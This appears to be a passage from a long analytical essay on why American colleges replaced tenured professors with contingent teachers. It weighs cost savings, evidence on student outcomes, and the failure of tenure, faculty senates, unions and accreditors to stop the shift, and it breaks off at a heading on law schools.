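If every department replaces a professor, every department ends up worse off. But a department that keeps its professor while the others replace theirs does even worse, because it is still harmed by their decisions and saves no money. So a chair could understand all this and still hire the adjunct. The AI Layoff Trap, a recent economic model of firms that replace workers with AI, has a similar structure.

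The number of units matters far less than the size of *c*. Even if only two colleges split the shared cost, each would bear $60,000, still less than $86,000. If *c* is below $86,000, replacing the professor is good for the institution too. If it is above $3.44 million, even the department would refuse. Between those figures, the replacement benefits the department but harms the institution. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *c*, though, and $120,000 could easily be too high.

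The saving is also uncertain, because the $131,000 average includes senior teachers and a newly hired professor would probably cost less. Whether colleges saved money overall is a separate question.

Also, at universities like Illinois State, the department keeps none of the saving. The salary has already gone to the central fund, so the chair is choosing between a temporary teacher and a cancelled class. The provost's office recommends whether to replace the professor, and since it is responsible for the whole institution, it should in theory count all of *c*. Under the model, the institution would then refill the post whenever that is worthwhile.

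It may not work out like that, because the savings come sooner than much of the cost. The provost has to balance this year's budget, and the $86,000 helps immediately. The shared cost may build up over years as professors take on extra committees and students get less advice, and it may never appear as a line in the budget. This delay can lead a central office to underestimate *c*, much as a department can ignore *c* because most of it falls on others.

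The shared burden probably also grows as professors leave. River Valley's education dean told Riffe that the further the college got from having tenured faculty, the more work fell on "those few who are here". A department of twenty professors can absorb the loss of one fairly easily, but a department of four may then be unable to staff a hiring committee. The first few replacements could therefore help the institution and later ones harm it, even though they all look much the same to the chair who makes them.

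### Growth and attrition

A university can also reduce the tenured share of its teaching staff without losing any professors, by adding teachers without tenure. Colby's counts show that roughly this happened nationally after 2002.

| Teaching posts | 2002 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, tenured | 256,923 | 272,603 | +15,680 |
| Full-time, tenure-track | 110,856 | 102,815 | −8,041 |
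| Full-time, contingent | 140,476 | 232,154 | +91,678 |
| Part-time | 476,462 | 573,500 | +97,038 |
| All posts | 984,717 | 1,181,072 | +196,355 |

Colleges added 196,355 posts, of which only 7,639 were full-time tenured or tenure-track. Full-time tenured and tenure-track posts rose from 367,779 to 375,418, but their share of all posts fell from 37.3% to 31.8%. To keep that share constant, colleges would have had to add about 73,000 such posts.

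National totals don't show losses at particular institutions. In a single year, River Valley went to 15 fewer tenured professors, 6 fewer tenure-track professors and 38 more contingent teachers. The national total of permanent posts rose slightly, so other colleges must have gained some.

When student numbers rise and a department hires three lecturers, people have little to object to. The students get their classes, the professors avoid teaching extra sections, and no professor loses anything that year. Professors' share of the teaching staff falls only because the total has grown, so someone who looks only at the list of professors will see no change.

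Attrition, which means shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave, also draws less opposition than dismissal. A university that dismisses a tenured professor makes an identifiable opponent, who has colleagues and perhaps a lawyer. A professor who retires usually leaves willingly, and the person who would have been hired next never learns that the job might have existed.

Universities also encourage people to leave. In April 2026, Syracuse University offered a voluntary retirement incentive to roughly 175 professors (Agnew, 2026, *Message From Provost Lois Agnew*). If Syracuse left some of the vacated posts empty or filled them with temporary teachers, it could reduce its permanent faculty without dismissing anyone.

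### Kahn's railway

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, named this kind of problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). His main example was the town's passenger railway. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway did not earn enough to continue, and commuters who had been avoiding it were dismayed when the line closed in May 1959.

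Each traveller had only chosen how to make one trip, but the railway used all those choices to decide whether to keep the whole service. None of the travellers had meant to influence that decision. Kahn argued that consumers can be victims of "the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose. When a hundred people each pick one option and the market responds to the total, the result may be one they would have rejected if asked about it directly.

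Kahn also suggested a hypothetical test in which each resident decides how much to pledge every year, perhaps through prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledges totaled more than people had been spending on tickets, losing the service was a market failure. Judging from his own case, Kahn thought the pledges would total more.

Nobody has run this test on universities. The closest are Kezar and Gehrke's surveys, which asked deans what share of contingent teachers they wanted but didn't mention the cost. A dean who wants more professors might change their mind if the money had to come from student scholarships, just as a traveller might like having a train but not enough to pay for it.

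The comparison works best for services that people rarely need. A train ticket pays for one journey but not for keeping a train available for the next snowstorm. Similarly, a course-by-course contract pays for the class but not for someone who will still be there in five years, when the department has to redesign its degree. The comparison works less well for responsibility, because Ithaca's travellers had no one to make a joint decision for them, while a university's president and board could decide what mix of teachers they want.

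### Why reversal costs so much

A department can hire an adjunct in August and commit itself only until December, but hiring a professor commits the university for much longer. A full-time teacher who costs $131,000 a year and stays for an assumed 30 years costs about $3.9 million in total, before pay rises and without discounting future years. It makes sense to approve permanent hires more slowly. River Valley's associate provost told Riffe that the university had to be sure of a programme's enrolment first, because nobody wants to make cuts after hiring someone permanently.

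Going back is harder still because the university has usually spent the savings on something else. Reversing a series of small, cheap hiring decisions can therefore require a single large and expensive one. The American Council of Trustees and Alumni's review of Cross and Goldenberg's book gives the example of the University of Virginia, which planned to hire 300 tenure-track professors at an estimated $130,000 each. That comes to $39 million. The review suggests that a university might manage such a shift only once in a generation.

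Administrators can partly reverse this result. River Valley's business dean sometimes combined four classes taught by adjuncts into one lecturer's job, to get a teacher who was committed to the university and not rushing between several campuses. Choices like this may help explain why full-time contingent posts grew so much after 2002. These posts give students a steadier teacher without committing the university to tenure, but they don't restore the research or committee work a professor would have done.

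### When temporary hiring is the better choice

In some cases the shared cost is close to zero. A university loses little by hiring a substitute for a professor who is on leave for a semester. The same is true when a practising accountant teaches one evening elective, because there may be no better-qualified permanent professor. River Valley's business dean said the college used some adjuncts by choice for such classes, and a nearby city gave it plenty of candidates. In *Making the Best of Both Worlds*, over a quarter of the administrators surveyed said their institutions benefited because contingent teachers tended to be superb or especially committed to students. If the temporary teacher is better than the likely alternative, *d* is negative, and replacing the professor can benefit everyone except the person who wanted the permanent job.

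Temporary hiring is also useful when future enrolment is uncertain. The TIAA Institute (2017), the research arm of a pension provider for teachers, reports that writers on university management have long seen heavily tenured faculties as an obstacle to responding to new market conditions. Some argue that tenure commitments can lead to a college's decline or failure. The worry about demand is reasonable, since American higher education enrolment has fallen by 10% since the Great Recession, according to Kelchen.

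Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. The earlier figures give a rough idea of its size. If students keep coming, the institution is $34,000 a year better off with a professor than with temporary teachers. If they stop coming, it can let a temporary contract lapse but must keep paying a professor $131,000. Let *p* be the probability that students keep coming, and assume that a professor without students does nothing else of value. Hiring the professor is worthwhile only if *p* × $34,000 > (1 − *p*) × $131,000, so *p* must be above about 79%. If the professor could do other work worth half the salary, *p* would only have to be above about 66%.

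These numbers depend on the assumed shared cost, but they show that a university can value its professors highly and still be right to wait before hiring one. The case for waiting is strongest for a new programme or a language that has suddenly become popular, and much weaker for introductory composition, which many students have to take every year. A department that has hired temporary teachers for the same required course ten years in a row has accepted the drawbacks of temporary hiring without using the flexibility it provides.

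Universities could use their own timetables to count the courses that temporary teachers have taught every year for a decade. If these courses accounted for most temporary teaching, uncertain demand would be a poor explanation for it.

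## What did it save, and what did it cost?

A department that hires part-time teachers to cover a retired professor's courses nearly always pays less for the teaching. Hurlburt and McGarrah's *Cost Savings or Cost Shifting* cites an estimate that part-time contingent teachers earn 64% less per hour than tenured and tenure-track ones. But the college can spend the savings elsewhere, or lose income because more students drop out. It may also end up with fewer people who can sit on committees and object to bad decisions.

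### Cheaper teachers and total spending

Hurlburt and McGarrah worked on the Delta Cost Project, which analysed American colleges' spending. They sorted colleges by the share of part-time contingent teachers and compared average pay and benefits in 2013. Among public four-year institutions, "few" meant a share below 11% and "many" a share above 22%. The thresholds were higher for the other two groups. All figures are per full-time equivalent, so two half-time teachers count as one.

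| Average pay and benefits | Few part-timers | Many part-timers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public four-year, per teacher | $138,970 | $105,136 | −24% |
| Public four-year, per employee | $100,260 | $86,702 | −14% |
| Private four-year, per teacher | $118,162 | $74,455 | −37% |
| Private four-year, per employee | $81,782 | $66,036 | −19% |
| Public two-year, per teacher | $89,609 | $76,353 | −15% |
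| Public two-year, per employee | $71,151 | $69,558 | −2% |

Teachers are only part of the workforce, so a saving on teachers is a smaller percentage of the cost of all employees. If teachers made up half the payroll and cost 24% less, while everyone else cost the same, the average cost per employee would fall by only 12%. The smaller percentage therefore doesn't show that colleges spent the rest of the savings on other staff.

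At public four-year institutions with many part-timers, non-faculty staff also cost 13% less, and full-time teachers' salaries were 8% lower. Hiring adjuncts doesn't directly lower other employees' pay, so these institutions probably paid less across the board. The types of institution also differed, with research universities making up 49% of the public group with few part-timers but only 13% of the group with many. Hurlburt and McGarrah suggest that colleges with many part-timers may have had less money. Their 2013 comparison therefore can't show how much a given college would save by hiring more part-timers.

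Their figures for 2003 to 2013 are more useful because they show how spending changed as colleges changed their staffing. At public four-year institutions where the part-time share grew by more than 7 percentage points, pay and benefits per teacher fell by 9% after inflation. Pay and benefits per teacher rose by 10.5% at those where the share fell or grew by less than 1 point.

Those public institutions do seem to have shifted costs. The ones with the most growth in part-timers raised spending per student by 4% on instruction and 6% on administration and maintenance. The ones with little or no growth in part-timers raised spending per student by 8% on instruction and cut it by 6% on administration and maintenance. Total academic spending, which includes teaching, student services and a share of overheads, grew at fairly similar rates in both groups. We would expect this pattern if public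 institutions used savings on teachers to pay for administration, although nobody traced the money from one budget to the other.

Private four-year colleges and public two-year colleges show little sign of this. Academic spending per student rose by 4% at the private colleges that shifted most heavily to part-timers, compared with 13% at those that made little or no such shift. At two-year colleges the figures were 1% and 6%. The colleges that relied more on part-timers also held down or cut their spending on administration. Hurlburt and McGarrah could not tell whether these colleges had decided to become more efficient or had run short of money and cut back everywhere.

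### Did colleges end up with more money?

If hiring contingent faculty improves a college's finances, its net revenue or reserves should rise at some point after its share of contingent faculty does. Hearn, Burns and Riffe (2017) tested this and several other possible benefits in *Academic Workforce Flexibility and Strategic Outcomes in Four-Year Colleges and Universities*, using data on about 1,200 institutions from 2002 to 2013. They compared each institution with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between institutions, such as location or prestige.

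They found no gain in net revenue at any of the six types of institution they studied, and a loss at public colleges that mainly award bachelor's degrees. That loss could be a fluke, because they ran 36 tests and about two would look significant by chance. The lack of any gain is harder to dismiss, because saving money is one of the main arguments for contingent hiring.

Hearn and colleagues found only one benefit, a lower ratio of students to faculty, which appeared in all six types. Students may have got smaller classes, but the researchers point out that colleges could instead have given their professors lighter teaching loads, which would have benefited the professors. They also cite earlier research that linked growth in contingent faculty to higher salaries for tenure-track faculty.

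In *Contingent Faculty Employment and Financial Stress in Public Universities*, Hearn and Burns (2021) studied the universities that most needed savings. The details here come from Times Higher Education's *Insecure academic contracts ‘fail to cut costs’* (2021). They sampled 143 public universities that began the study in the bottom third for their primary reserve ratio, which compares a university's usable reserves with its yearly expenses. Between 2003 and 2014, raising or lowering the share of contingent faculty had no effect on the ratio in the same year, or one, three or five years later.

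Adjuncts could still cost less than professors. A university that saves $1 million on teachers and spends it on laboratories will have the same reserves as before. Universities may also hire more contingent teachers because their finances are getting worse, which could hide a real financial benefit. Hearn and Burns could not rule this out with their statistical tests, and they suggest that the returns might be greater at universities that are not already in financial difficulty.

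There is therefore good evidence that hiring adjuncts saves money on each teacher, but not that it brings the institution a lasting gain. A provost who approves adjuncts to rescue a weak budget is relying on a benefit that Hearn and Burns looked for at financially weak universities and did not find.

### What happened to students

A student's grade is a poor measure of how well someone taught them, because some teachers mark more generously than others. Students also choose their courses, so keen students may end up with certain kinds of teacher. The better studies try to address both problems by looking at a student's first course in a subject and what the student did next.

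Bettinger and Long (2010), in *Does Cheaper Mean Better*, followed more than 43,000 students who entered public four-year colleges in Ohio in 1998 or 1999. They compared students whose first teacher in a subject was a part-time adjunct with students whose first teacher was full-time. Because students can choose their teachers, they used changes in each department's staff from term to term. If two professors take sabbaticals in the autumn, students who enrol that term are more likely to get an adjunct, regardless of their talent or interest.

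Adjuncts had a small positive effect or no effect on how much students later studied the subject. The effect was especially positive in education, engineering and the sciences. In subjects tied to a profession, older adjuncts did better than full-time teachers, perhaps because the adjuncts had worked in the industry. Bettinger and Long had no data on course grades, so they could not test whether the students had learned more.

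Bettinger and Long's earlier paper on Ohio students, *Do College Instructors Matter*, used different methods and found that adjuncts and graduate assistants slightly reduced students' later interest in a subject. The harm was in the humanities, while some technical and professional fields showed benefits. Bettinger and Long think their later method deals better with bias. Since changing the method reversed the sign of a small average effect, the true average is probably near zero. The benefit in technical and professional fields appeared in both papers and seems more reliable.

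In *Does Contractual Form Matter* (2018), Ran and Xu divided contingent teachers into "short-term", with contracts of a year or less, and "long-term", with contracts of more than a year. The working-paper version, *How and Why Do Adjunct Instructors Affect Students' Academic Outcomes* (2017), covers about 156,000 students who entered public colleges in one unnamed state between 2005 and 2010. Ran and Xu compared each student's results across subjects where the student's first teachers had different kinds of contract, and also compared sections of the same course. The table gives the results for four-year colleges, with long-term contingent teachers as the baseline.

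| First teacher in the subject | Grade in first course | Chance of taking a second course | Grade in second course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term contingent | +0.16 | −1.7 percentage points | −0.02 |
| Tenure-track | −0.10 | +1.0 percentage points | No clear difference |
| Tenured | −0.17 | +1.5 percentage points | No clear difference |

Students of short-term teachers got first-course grades about a third of a point higher, on a scale of 0 to 4, than students of tenured teachers, roughly the difference between a B and a B+. But they were about three percentage points less likely to take a second course in the subject, which 43% of students did on average. A short-term teacher who introduces 200 students a year to a subject would therefore send about six fewer of them on to a second course than a tenured teacher would, a difference a department chair could easily miss.

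The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. When Ran and Xu used a method similar to Bettinger and Long's, the estimated effect of a short-term teacher on the chance that a student takes a second course went from −1.7 to −32 percentage points. A 32-point drop is about three quarters of the average rate, which is hard to believe for one introductory course.

*Are Tenure Track Professors Better Teachers?* (Figlio, Schapiro and Soter, 2015) found the opposite result at Northwestern, a private research university. It studied the first-term classes of eight cohorts of new students. Students who started a subject with a contingent teacher were more likely to continue in it and did better in later classes than students who started with a tenured or tenure-track professor.

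### Why the student studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "adjunct", which meant anyone part-time in Ohio and anyone off the tenure track at Northwestern. Conversable Economist's *Measuring Teaching Quality in Higher Education* (2021) quotes Figlio and Schapiro's warning that contingent teachers at Northwestern often had renewable three-year contracts and that most were on at least their second. Ran and Xu would have classed such teachers as long-term, so their results conflict with Northwestern's much less than they appear to. However, long-term teachers in Ran and Xu's state did no better than professors at keeping students in a subject.

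Selection may explain why Northwestern's teachers did better than that. A university that hires people specifically to teach and reviews them every three years can keep the good ones, while a department that needs someone in August may have to take whoever is free. Some economists argue that temporary contracts let employers try out workers cheaply, but this improves teaching only if someone checks the teaching before renewing the contract. Ran and Xu found no sign of such screening in their state, where teachers who stayed beyond their first year were no better at keeping students in a subject than those who left.

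Different kinds of people may also have taken these jobs over time. In Ran and Xu's data, contingent teachers hired before 2001 were more likely than later hires to have doctorates and full-time posts, and their students were more likely to continue in the subject. Most later hires came from schools or from jobs outside education, where they typically earned less than the median. They don't look much like the experienced professionals who may have helped Ohio's engineering students in the late 1990s.

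Working conditions seem to matter too. In *Limited contracts, limited quality*, Zhu (2021) found that first-semester students at public colleges in Arkansas had worse outcomes with adjuncts than with full-time teachers. Among teachers who had worked in both kinds of post, the same teacher's students did better when the teacher was full-time, so talent can't be the whole explanation. Better conditions may not account for all of the difference, because teachers who move from adjunct to full-time work may have gained experience, and colleges may promote people who are already improving.

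Ran and Xu's data fit this explanation, at least in part. When they accounted for teachers' qualifications, full-time status and work history, long-term contingent teachers and professors no longer differed in how well they kept students in a subject. These factors explained over half of the difference between short-term and long-term teachers at four-year colleges, but only about a quarter at two-year colleges.

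The evidence of harm is strongest at two-year colleges. *Instruction Quality or Working Condition*, a 2020 study of six community colleges, found that students who took remedial or introductory courses with part-time teachers were less likely to enrol in later ones. *The Impacts of Different Types of College Instructors* (Xu and Ran, 2021), which looked at students' whole first semester, found that two-year students who took many courses with temporary adjuncts were more likely to leave college and earned fewer credits later. But their earnings did not suffer in the short to medium term, and at four-year colleges the type of teacher made no significant difference to academic results or earnings.

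Ran and Xu's working paper had also found a harmful effect on staying in college at four-year institutions, so the four-year result looks fragile. Hearn and colleagues likewise found no link between contingent hiring and graduation rates in five of their six types of four-year institution. The exception was private doctoral universities, where graduation rates fell.

This evidence supports longer contracts and full-time jobs more than it supports tenure. In the state Ran and Xu studied, only one of the two-year colleges had any tenured or tenure-track teachers, so their findings for those colleges compare one kind of contingent teacher with another. A college that converted its one-term contracts into three-year, full-time posts might avoid much of the harm to students without offering tenure.

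### Who can sit on a committee and object

Professors also approve courses, choose new colleagues and help decide whether someone has committed misconduct. Administrators told federal auditors that part-time teachers generally aren't paid for this work. Most part-time teachers also have contracts of less than a year, which a college can usually let lapse without giving a reason. A teacher whose contract lapsed after opposing the dean would therefore struggle to prove retaliation. This gives part-time teachers a reason to keep quiet, though it doesn't show how many do.

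Even a permanent contract gives limited protection if administrators alone decide when to end it. In *Faculty Privilege*, a draft marked preliminary and incomplete, Masten (2024) argues that tenure became secure only where professors gained real authority over appointments and dismissals. One historian found 68 dismissals of professors with indefinite appointments between 1860 and 1914, 62 of them without a hearing. As late as 1955, only 26 of 80 surveyed colleges required faculty to act on tenure recommendations. If Masten is right, tenured professors protect one another partly by sitting on the panels that review appointments and dismissals, and a college with very few tenured professors may struggle to find independent members.

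Masten also offers a reason why secure professors are more willing to do committee work. This work takes time away from research, and a professor's value to other universities depends heavily on research. An administrator could promise a reward for running a degree programme and then break the promise, leaving the professor with fewer publications and worse prospects elsewhere. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Job security that colleagues help to enforce makes it safer to accept the work. An adjunct who hopes for a research career loses the same time but has much less protection.

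Masten tested the link with research by combining surveys of faculty authority from around 1920, 1940, 1970 and 2001 with data on publications. Institutions where professors had more say over appointments and dismissals published more per professor. But research universities may simply have given their professors more power, so Masten estimated what would have happened in 1970 if institutions had made the opposite choice. Faculty authority raised research output at the institutions that had granted it, but would have lowered output at those where administrators had kept control. Masten found no evidence of a causal effect in the 2001 data.

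So a loss of faculty authority probably harms research at some universities but not others. Publication counts also don't measure whether committees catch bad hires or unsound courses. Critics of faculty governance say it is slow and leaves no one clearly responsible. Hearn and colleagues quote Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, who thought professors were more likely to accept, reject or comment on changes than to propose them. That is a fair criticism of a body that is supposed to lead, but a review committee's job is to accept, reject and comment.

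National counts of teaching posts give a rough idea of how much hiring and reviewing might fall to the remaining professors. There were about 1.68 contingent posts for every full-time tenured or tenure-track post in 2002, and about 2.15 in 2023. If only these professors hired and reviewed contingent teachers, each would have about 28% more teachers to hire and review. The counts don't measure the hours professors actually spend on this work, because departments may skip the reviews or give the work to administrators or full-time contingent teachers.

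Other claims about the drawbacks of casual teaching rest mostly on argument. Hearn and colleagues list several from the literature, including the expense of constant recruitment, problems when one teacher hands work over to another, and a shortage of people committed to governance, but their own statistical models don't measure any of these directly.

In *The Role of Academic Affairs in Supporting VITAL Faculty on Campus*, a guide for university leaders, Kezar and Culver (2024) write that many campus needs, such as assessing what students have learned, go unmet as tenure-track numbers shrink. They add that campuses have not budgeted for supporting contingent teachers. Both claims are plausible, but the guide does not measure either. They also attribute falling graduation and retention rates to a lack of support, which is a stronger claim than the mixed results of student studies justify.

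Kezar and Culver also cite a University of Michigan study in which most contingent teachers stayed for decades. If that is common, some universities already employ experienced teachers who could help run the institution but have been left out. Including them would be easier than finding new professors, but it would not make them independent, because even after decades they would still need their annual contracts renewed.

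Course grades offer some evidence of how job insecurity might affect a teacher's willingness to hold students to a standard. Short-term teachers in Ran and Xu's study gave higher grades, but their students did no better in the next course. Ran and Xu suggest that insecure teachers may make courses easier or mark more generously to get good student evaluations. They did not test this directly, and short-term teachers could instead be better at preparing students for their own exams. If insecurity is the explanation, casual contracts have weakened grading, the check that universities carry out most often.

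### What a department's accounts leave out

A department's accounts record what it pays its teachers, so savings on pay appear within the year, unless the central administration has already taken back the salary. A fall in enrolment in later courses may also reduce the department's income. But the chair would have trouble distinguishing six missing students from normal variation in demand. In the earlier model of shared costs, the department bears this kind of loss alone.

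Most of the other costs don't appear in the department's accounts. When a student leaves college, every department that would have taught them loses enrolment, and the one whose course discouraged them may lose very little. If the university hires an administrator to coordinate part-time teachers, the salary may come from a central budget. A professor who joins an extra hiring committee usually gets no extra pay, but an article comes out late or a student waits longer for advice. Generous grades may even look like good teaching. And if a lecturer decides not to report a colleague's misconduct because contracts are up for renewal, there is nothing to record.

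## Why did tenure, faculty senates, accreditors and unions not stop it?

When casualization began in American universities, tenure already protected professors from dismissal, elected faculty senates advised on academic policy, outside accreditors inspected colleges, and some teachers had unions. These safeguards existed mainly for other purposes, and none could reliably stop a department from replacing a retired professor with temporary teachers.

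### Tenure

In 2020, 87% of America's roughly 1,400 four-year institutions still reported having a tenure system, according to the AAUP. But tenure only restricts how a university can remove professors, and doesn't oblige it to replace those who leave.

Marc Stein, a historian at San Francisco State University, describes this process in the AAUP's *The End of Faculty Tenure and the Transformation of Higher Education*. In 2021 his university's tenured and tenure-track faculty shrank by about 5%, the largest drop in at least a decade. Unexpected resignations, retirements and deaths apparently explained some of the loss. Stein saw no move to replace these colleagues with tenure-track hires, although a new assistant professor costs much less than the average departing professor.

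Colleges could also create full-time posts outside the tenure system without abolishing tenure or dismissing any professors. AAUP policy is that nearly every full-time teacher should be either tenured or on probation for tenure, with probation lasting at most seven years. Colleges came close to this in 1969, when only 3.2% of full-time posts were ineligible for tenure, according to the AAUP. In 2023, about 38% were ineligible, according to Colby's counts.

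Tenure protected the people who had it. AAUP's *Contingent Appointments and the Academic Profession* (2003), a policy statement with more recent figures, reports that colleges cut more than 57,000 contingent posts in the first year of the pandemic, or 6.9% of the total. Administrators had hired contingent faculty partly because their posts were easy to cut.

### What professors had to gain

A professor with a secure job has less reason to fight to keep a retired colleague's post. Professors are also accused of having gained from casual hiring, because other people taught the classes they didn't want. The AAUP accepts some of the blame on their behalf in its policy statement, which says that "both faculty and administrators participated in the decisions" behind the heavy use of contingent teachers.

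Teaching loads are consistent with the charge. In 1969, full-time teachers with at least nine hours of classes a week outnumbered those with six or fewer by 1.5 to 1. The tenure-track load later halved at the elite universities that Cross and Goldenberg studied. By 2003, the AAUP was reporting that full-time contingent teachers taught 50% more hours than tenure-track ones at doctoral institutions, and 15% more at other four-year institutions. At San Francisco State, a full-time lecturer now teaches ten courses a year, while a professor teaches six.

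Suppose a department there has twelve professors, and each drops from seven courses a year to six. Twelve courses then need a teacher. The university could hire two more professors, or hire one full-time lecturer for ten of the courses and pay someone part-time for the other two. The professors get the same relief either way, so they have little reason to hold out for the more expensive option.

The usual reply is that professors lost time too. AAUP's *Background Facts on Contingent Faculty Positions* points out that when a smaller proportion of faculty are on the tenure track, fewer people share the work of advising students, setting the curriculum and serving on committees. Professors also have to do research, so teaching less doesn't necessarily reduce their total workload.

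Both accounts can be true because the gain and the loss come at different times. A professor gets the lighter teaching load at once, while the extra committee work builds up as colleagues retire, and someone close to retirement may avoid most of it. This evidence suggests that the people best placed to object benefited from the arrangement, at least at research universities, but it doesn't show that professors sought casual hiring in order to teach less. Professors at colleges that expect little research had much less to gain.

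### Faculty senates

A faculty senate is an elected body that advises a university's leaders, mainly on academic matters such as courses and degree requirements. The senate of the California State University system noticed the decline in tenure. Stein, writing for the AAUP, reports that in 2016 the senate asked the chancellor to set up a task force on the proportion of faculty who were tenured or on the tenure track, and the chancellor agreed. In 2018 the task force reported that too low a proportion could harm education and recommended that each campus draw up a plan with targets.

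Most of its recommendations had not been adopted when Stein wrote. The tenured and tenure-track share of faculty, measured in full-time equivalents, fell from 66.6% in 2004 to 54.4% in 2021. Between 2011 and 2021 the system went from about 9,800 to 10,800 tenured and tenure-track faculty, but lecturers increased faster, from 6,000 to 9,000. A senate could therefore have asked for more professors and got them without stopping the fall in their share.

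The senate could persuade the chancellor to commission a study, but it could not make campuses fund its recommendations. Professors have been more effective where they made the decision themselves, as Masten argues they did over appointments and dismissals. But at universities like Illinois State, the president decides whether to refill a vacant post.

Senates also represented a shrinking part of the faculty. In a survey described in AAUP's *The Inclusion in Governance of Faculty Members Holding Contingent Appointments*, about three quarters of respondents said that full-time contingent teachers at their institution could serve in governance roles, but only about a quarter said the same of part-timers. The teachers who knew most about casual hiring therefore often could not serve. Some institutions have since given contingent faculty voting rights. In a 2022 survey cited by Stein, 48% of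 chief academic officers said theirs had done so.

### Unions

Unions can bargain over money, which senates usually can't. But in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the federal law protecting collective bargaining does not cover faculty who exercise managerial authority. The law professor Karen Cross explains in *Deregulation and the 'Gig Academy'* (2022) that the ruling effectively excluded most faculty at private institutions from that protection. Professors could count as managers because of their say over academic matters, even if they had no control over the hiring budget.

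Contingent teachers usually lack that authority, so the ruling should not stop them from forming unions. But it gives private universities a perverse incentive, because letting part-timers take part in governance strengthens a university's legal case against their union.

The Yeshiva ruling can't be the main reason unions failed to stop casualization. State law governs bargaining at public colleges, and contingent teachers are most common at two-year colleges, which are mostly public. Unions were not especially weak in higher education either. Cross reports that 27% of faculty belonged to unions in 2012, compared with 12% of the American workforce in 2010.

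A bigger difficulty may be that professors and adjuncts often bargain separately. Of the 31 new faculty bargaining units certified in 2016, 22 were for contingent teachers, and seven of those covered only part-timers. An adjuncts' union gives priority to its members' pay and contract renewals. If a university merges several part-time posts into one professorship and hires an outsider, the members who held those posts lose their jobs. Stein complains that campaigns to raise lecturers' pay, which unions often lead, do not also try to stop the decline in tenure.

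Raising part-timers' pay makes casual hiring less attractive, but the raise would have to be large. On the earlier figures from California's community colleges, a 20% raise would only cut the saving on each post from $86,000 to $77,000 a year.

A union can change the mix of tenured and untenured posts when it bargains over that mix directly, as the faculty union at Western Michigan University did. It won a contract that opened tenure to a group of specialist teachers, and the AAUP reports that the tenured share of the faculty rose from 35% in 2002 to 48% in 2010.

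### Federal data, students and rankings

Better public information might have put outside pressure on colleges, but the federal government stopped funding its national survey of faculty after 2004. According to Inside Higher Ed, nobody surveyed colleges about their tenure practices again until the AAUP did in 2022. That left an 18-year gap in survey data on how many institutions were replacing tenured posts with contingent ones. The 2004 survey was also the last federal source of faculty data by discipline, so it became hard to tell whether history departments, for example, were relying more on adjuncts than chemistry departments.

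The yearly federal census continued, but it lets each college decide who counts as part-time. It also counts posts, so students can't tell from it who teaches the courses. In a resolution, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) complained that colleges did not have to disclose the percentage of courses taught by contingent faculty. So an applicant comparing two colleges might not be able to find out whether a professor or a temporary lecturer would teach first-year writing.

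Disclosure can work in other fields. Cross describes a study of Los Angeles restaurants, which had to display hygiene grades in their windows, so diners could see the grade and go somewhere else. An A brought in 5% more revenue than a B, and the grade cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

College applicants already face so much information that one financial aid administrator called it "a blizzard of white noise". Many also have to consider price, distance and whether they will get in. A student may care who teaches the courses but have no affordable alternative nearby. Cross is therefore sceptical that staffing figures would change many students' choices, although she thinks they could embarrass colleges into acting.

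Stein wants rankings to include the proportion of tenured and tenure-track faculty, which would save applicants from finding and interpreting it themselves. But such a ranking could mislead them, because the studies of student outcomes found that some contingent teachers do as well as professors or better. A college could therefore rise in the ranking without teaching its students any better.

### The AAUP's limits

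The AAUP's guideline, set in 1980 and reaffirmed in 2003, says that contingent faculty should provide no more than 15% of an institution's total instruction and no more than 25% of any department's. The AAUP wanted colleges to reserve these appointments for specialised fields and emergencies, such as replacing a professor on sabbatical.

In the three states GAO studied, contingent teachers' share of courses at four-year public institutions was at least three times the AAUP's institution-wide limit. The AAUP could publish reports and try to persuade universities, but it did not control their budgets and could not withhold federal money from a college that ignored it. The guideline was also so strict that a college already at 50% might see no point in trying to meet it.

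### Accreditors

Accreditors, the private bodies that inspect colleges, had much more power. American students can get federal financial aid only at colleges that a recognised accreditor has approved, so losing approval could close a college that depends on tuition.

For the AAUP's *Looking the Other Way?* (2008), Earl Henry examined the handbooks of seven regional accrediting bodies. The term "contingent faculty" appeared nowhere in the standards, though the handbooks and their supplements ran to nearly 1,000 pages. Most of the seven recommended a "sufficient" or "adequate" number of full-time faculty without giving a figure. The New England commission told colleges to avoid "undue dependence" on part-timers but let each college decide what that meant. The North Central commission had no written rule against an entirely part-time faculty. In 1999, Cross notes, it accredited Jones International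 University, an online institution where 96% of the faculty were adjuncts.

Later standards were still so vague that a college with 30% full-time teachers and one with 80% could both claim to comply. In its 2019 criteria, the Higher Learning Commission, which grew out of the North Central commission, asked for "sufficient numbers and continuity of faculty members" for work inside and outside the classroom. The New England Commission of Higher Education's 2021 standards called for an adequate number of faculty and academic staff with enough time for their essential duties.

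Enforcement was also weak. In the late 1990s, the activist Keith Hoeller complained to the Department of Education that the Northwest commission was not enforcing its own faculty policies. The commission answered that it had never meant its standards to apply to part-timers. Infrequent reviews also made it hard to intervene. According to the American Historical Association, colleges undergo full accreditation every ten years, and in that time a department could hire temporary teachers for the same courses ten times.

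By 2013, accreditors had heard the argument that the changing faculty was their concern. The Council for Higher Education Accreditation hosted a meeting on the subject, and the resulting paper called for accreditors' attention because of the harm to students and institutions (CHEA, 2013).

Accreditors avoided staffing numbers on the grounds that if students learn and graduate, the college should decide for itself whom to employ. Since the early 2000s, many have moved from checking a college's resources, such as teachers and libraries, to checking what happens to its students. The engineering accreditor dropped its minimum number of full-time faculty during this shift.

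This argument is fair if accreditors can measure the results well, but often they can't. One community college had a loan default rate of 50% because only two students in the group had borrowed and one of them defaulted. Graduation rates also depend heavily on which students a college admits. The small drop in second-course enrolment that Ran and Xu found would be very hard to see in such figures, and weaker committees might not affect the figures for years.

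Accreditors could still act on vague standards. In June 2007, the Southern commission refused one college's candidacy and put another institution on probation, partly because each had too few full-time faculty. Both also had other problems, so it is unclear whether the shortage alone would have led to either decision.

### The exception in law schools

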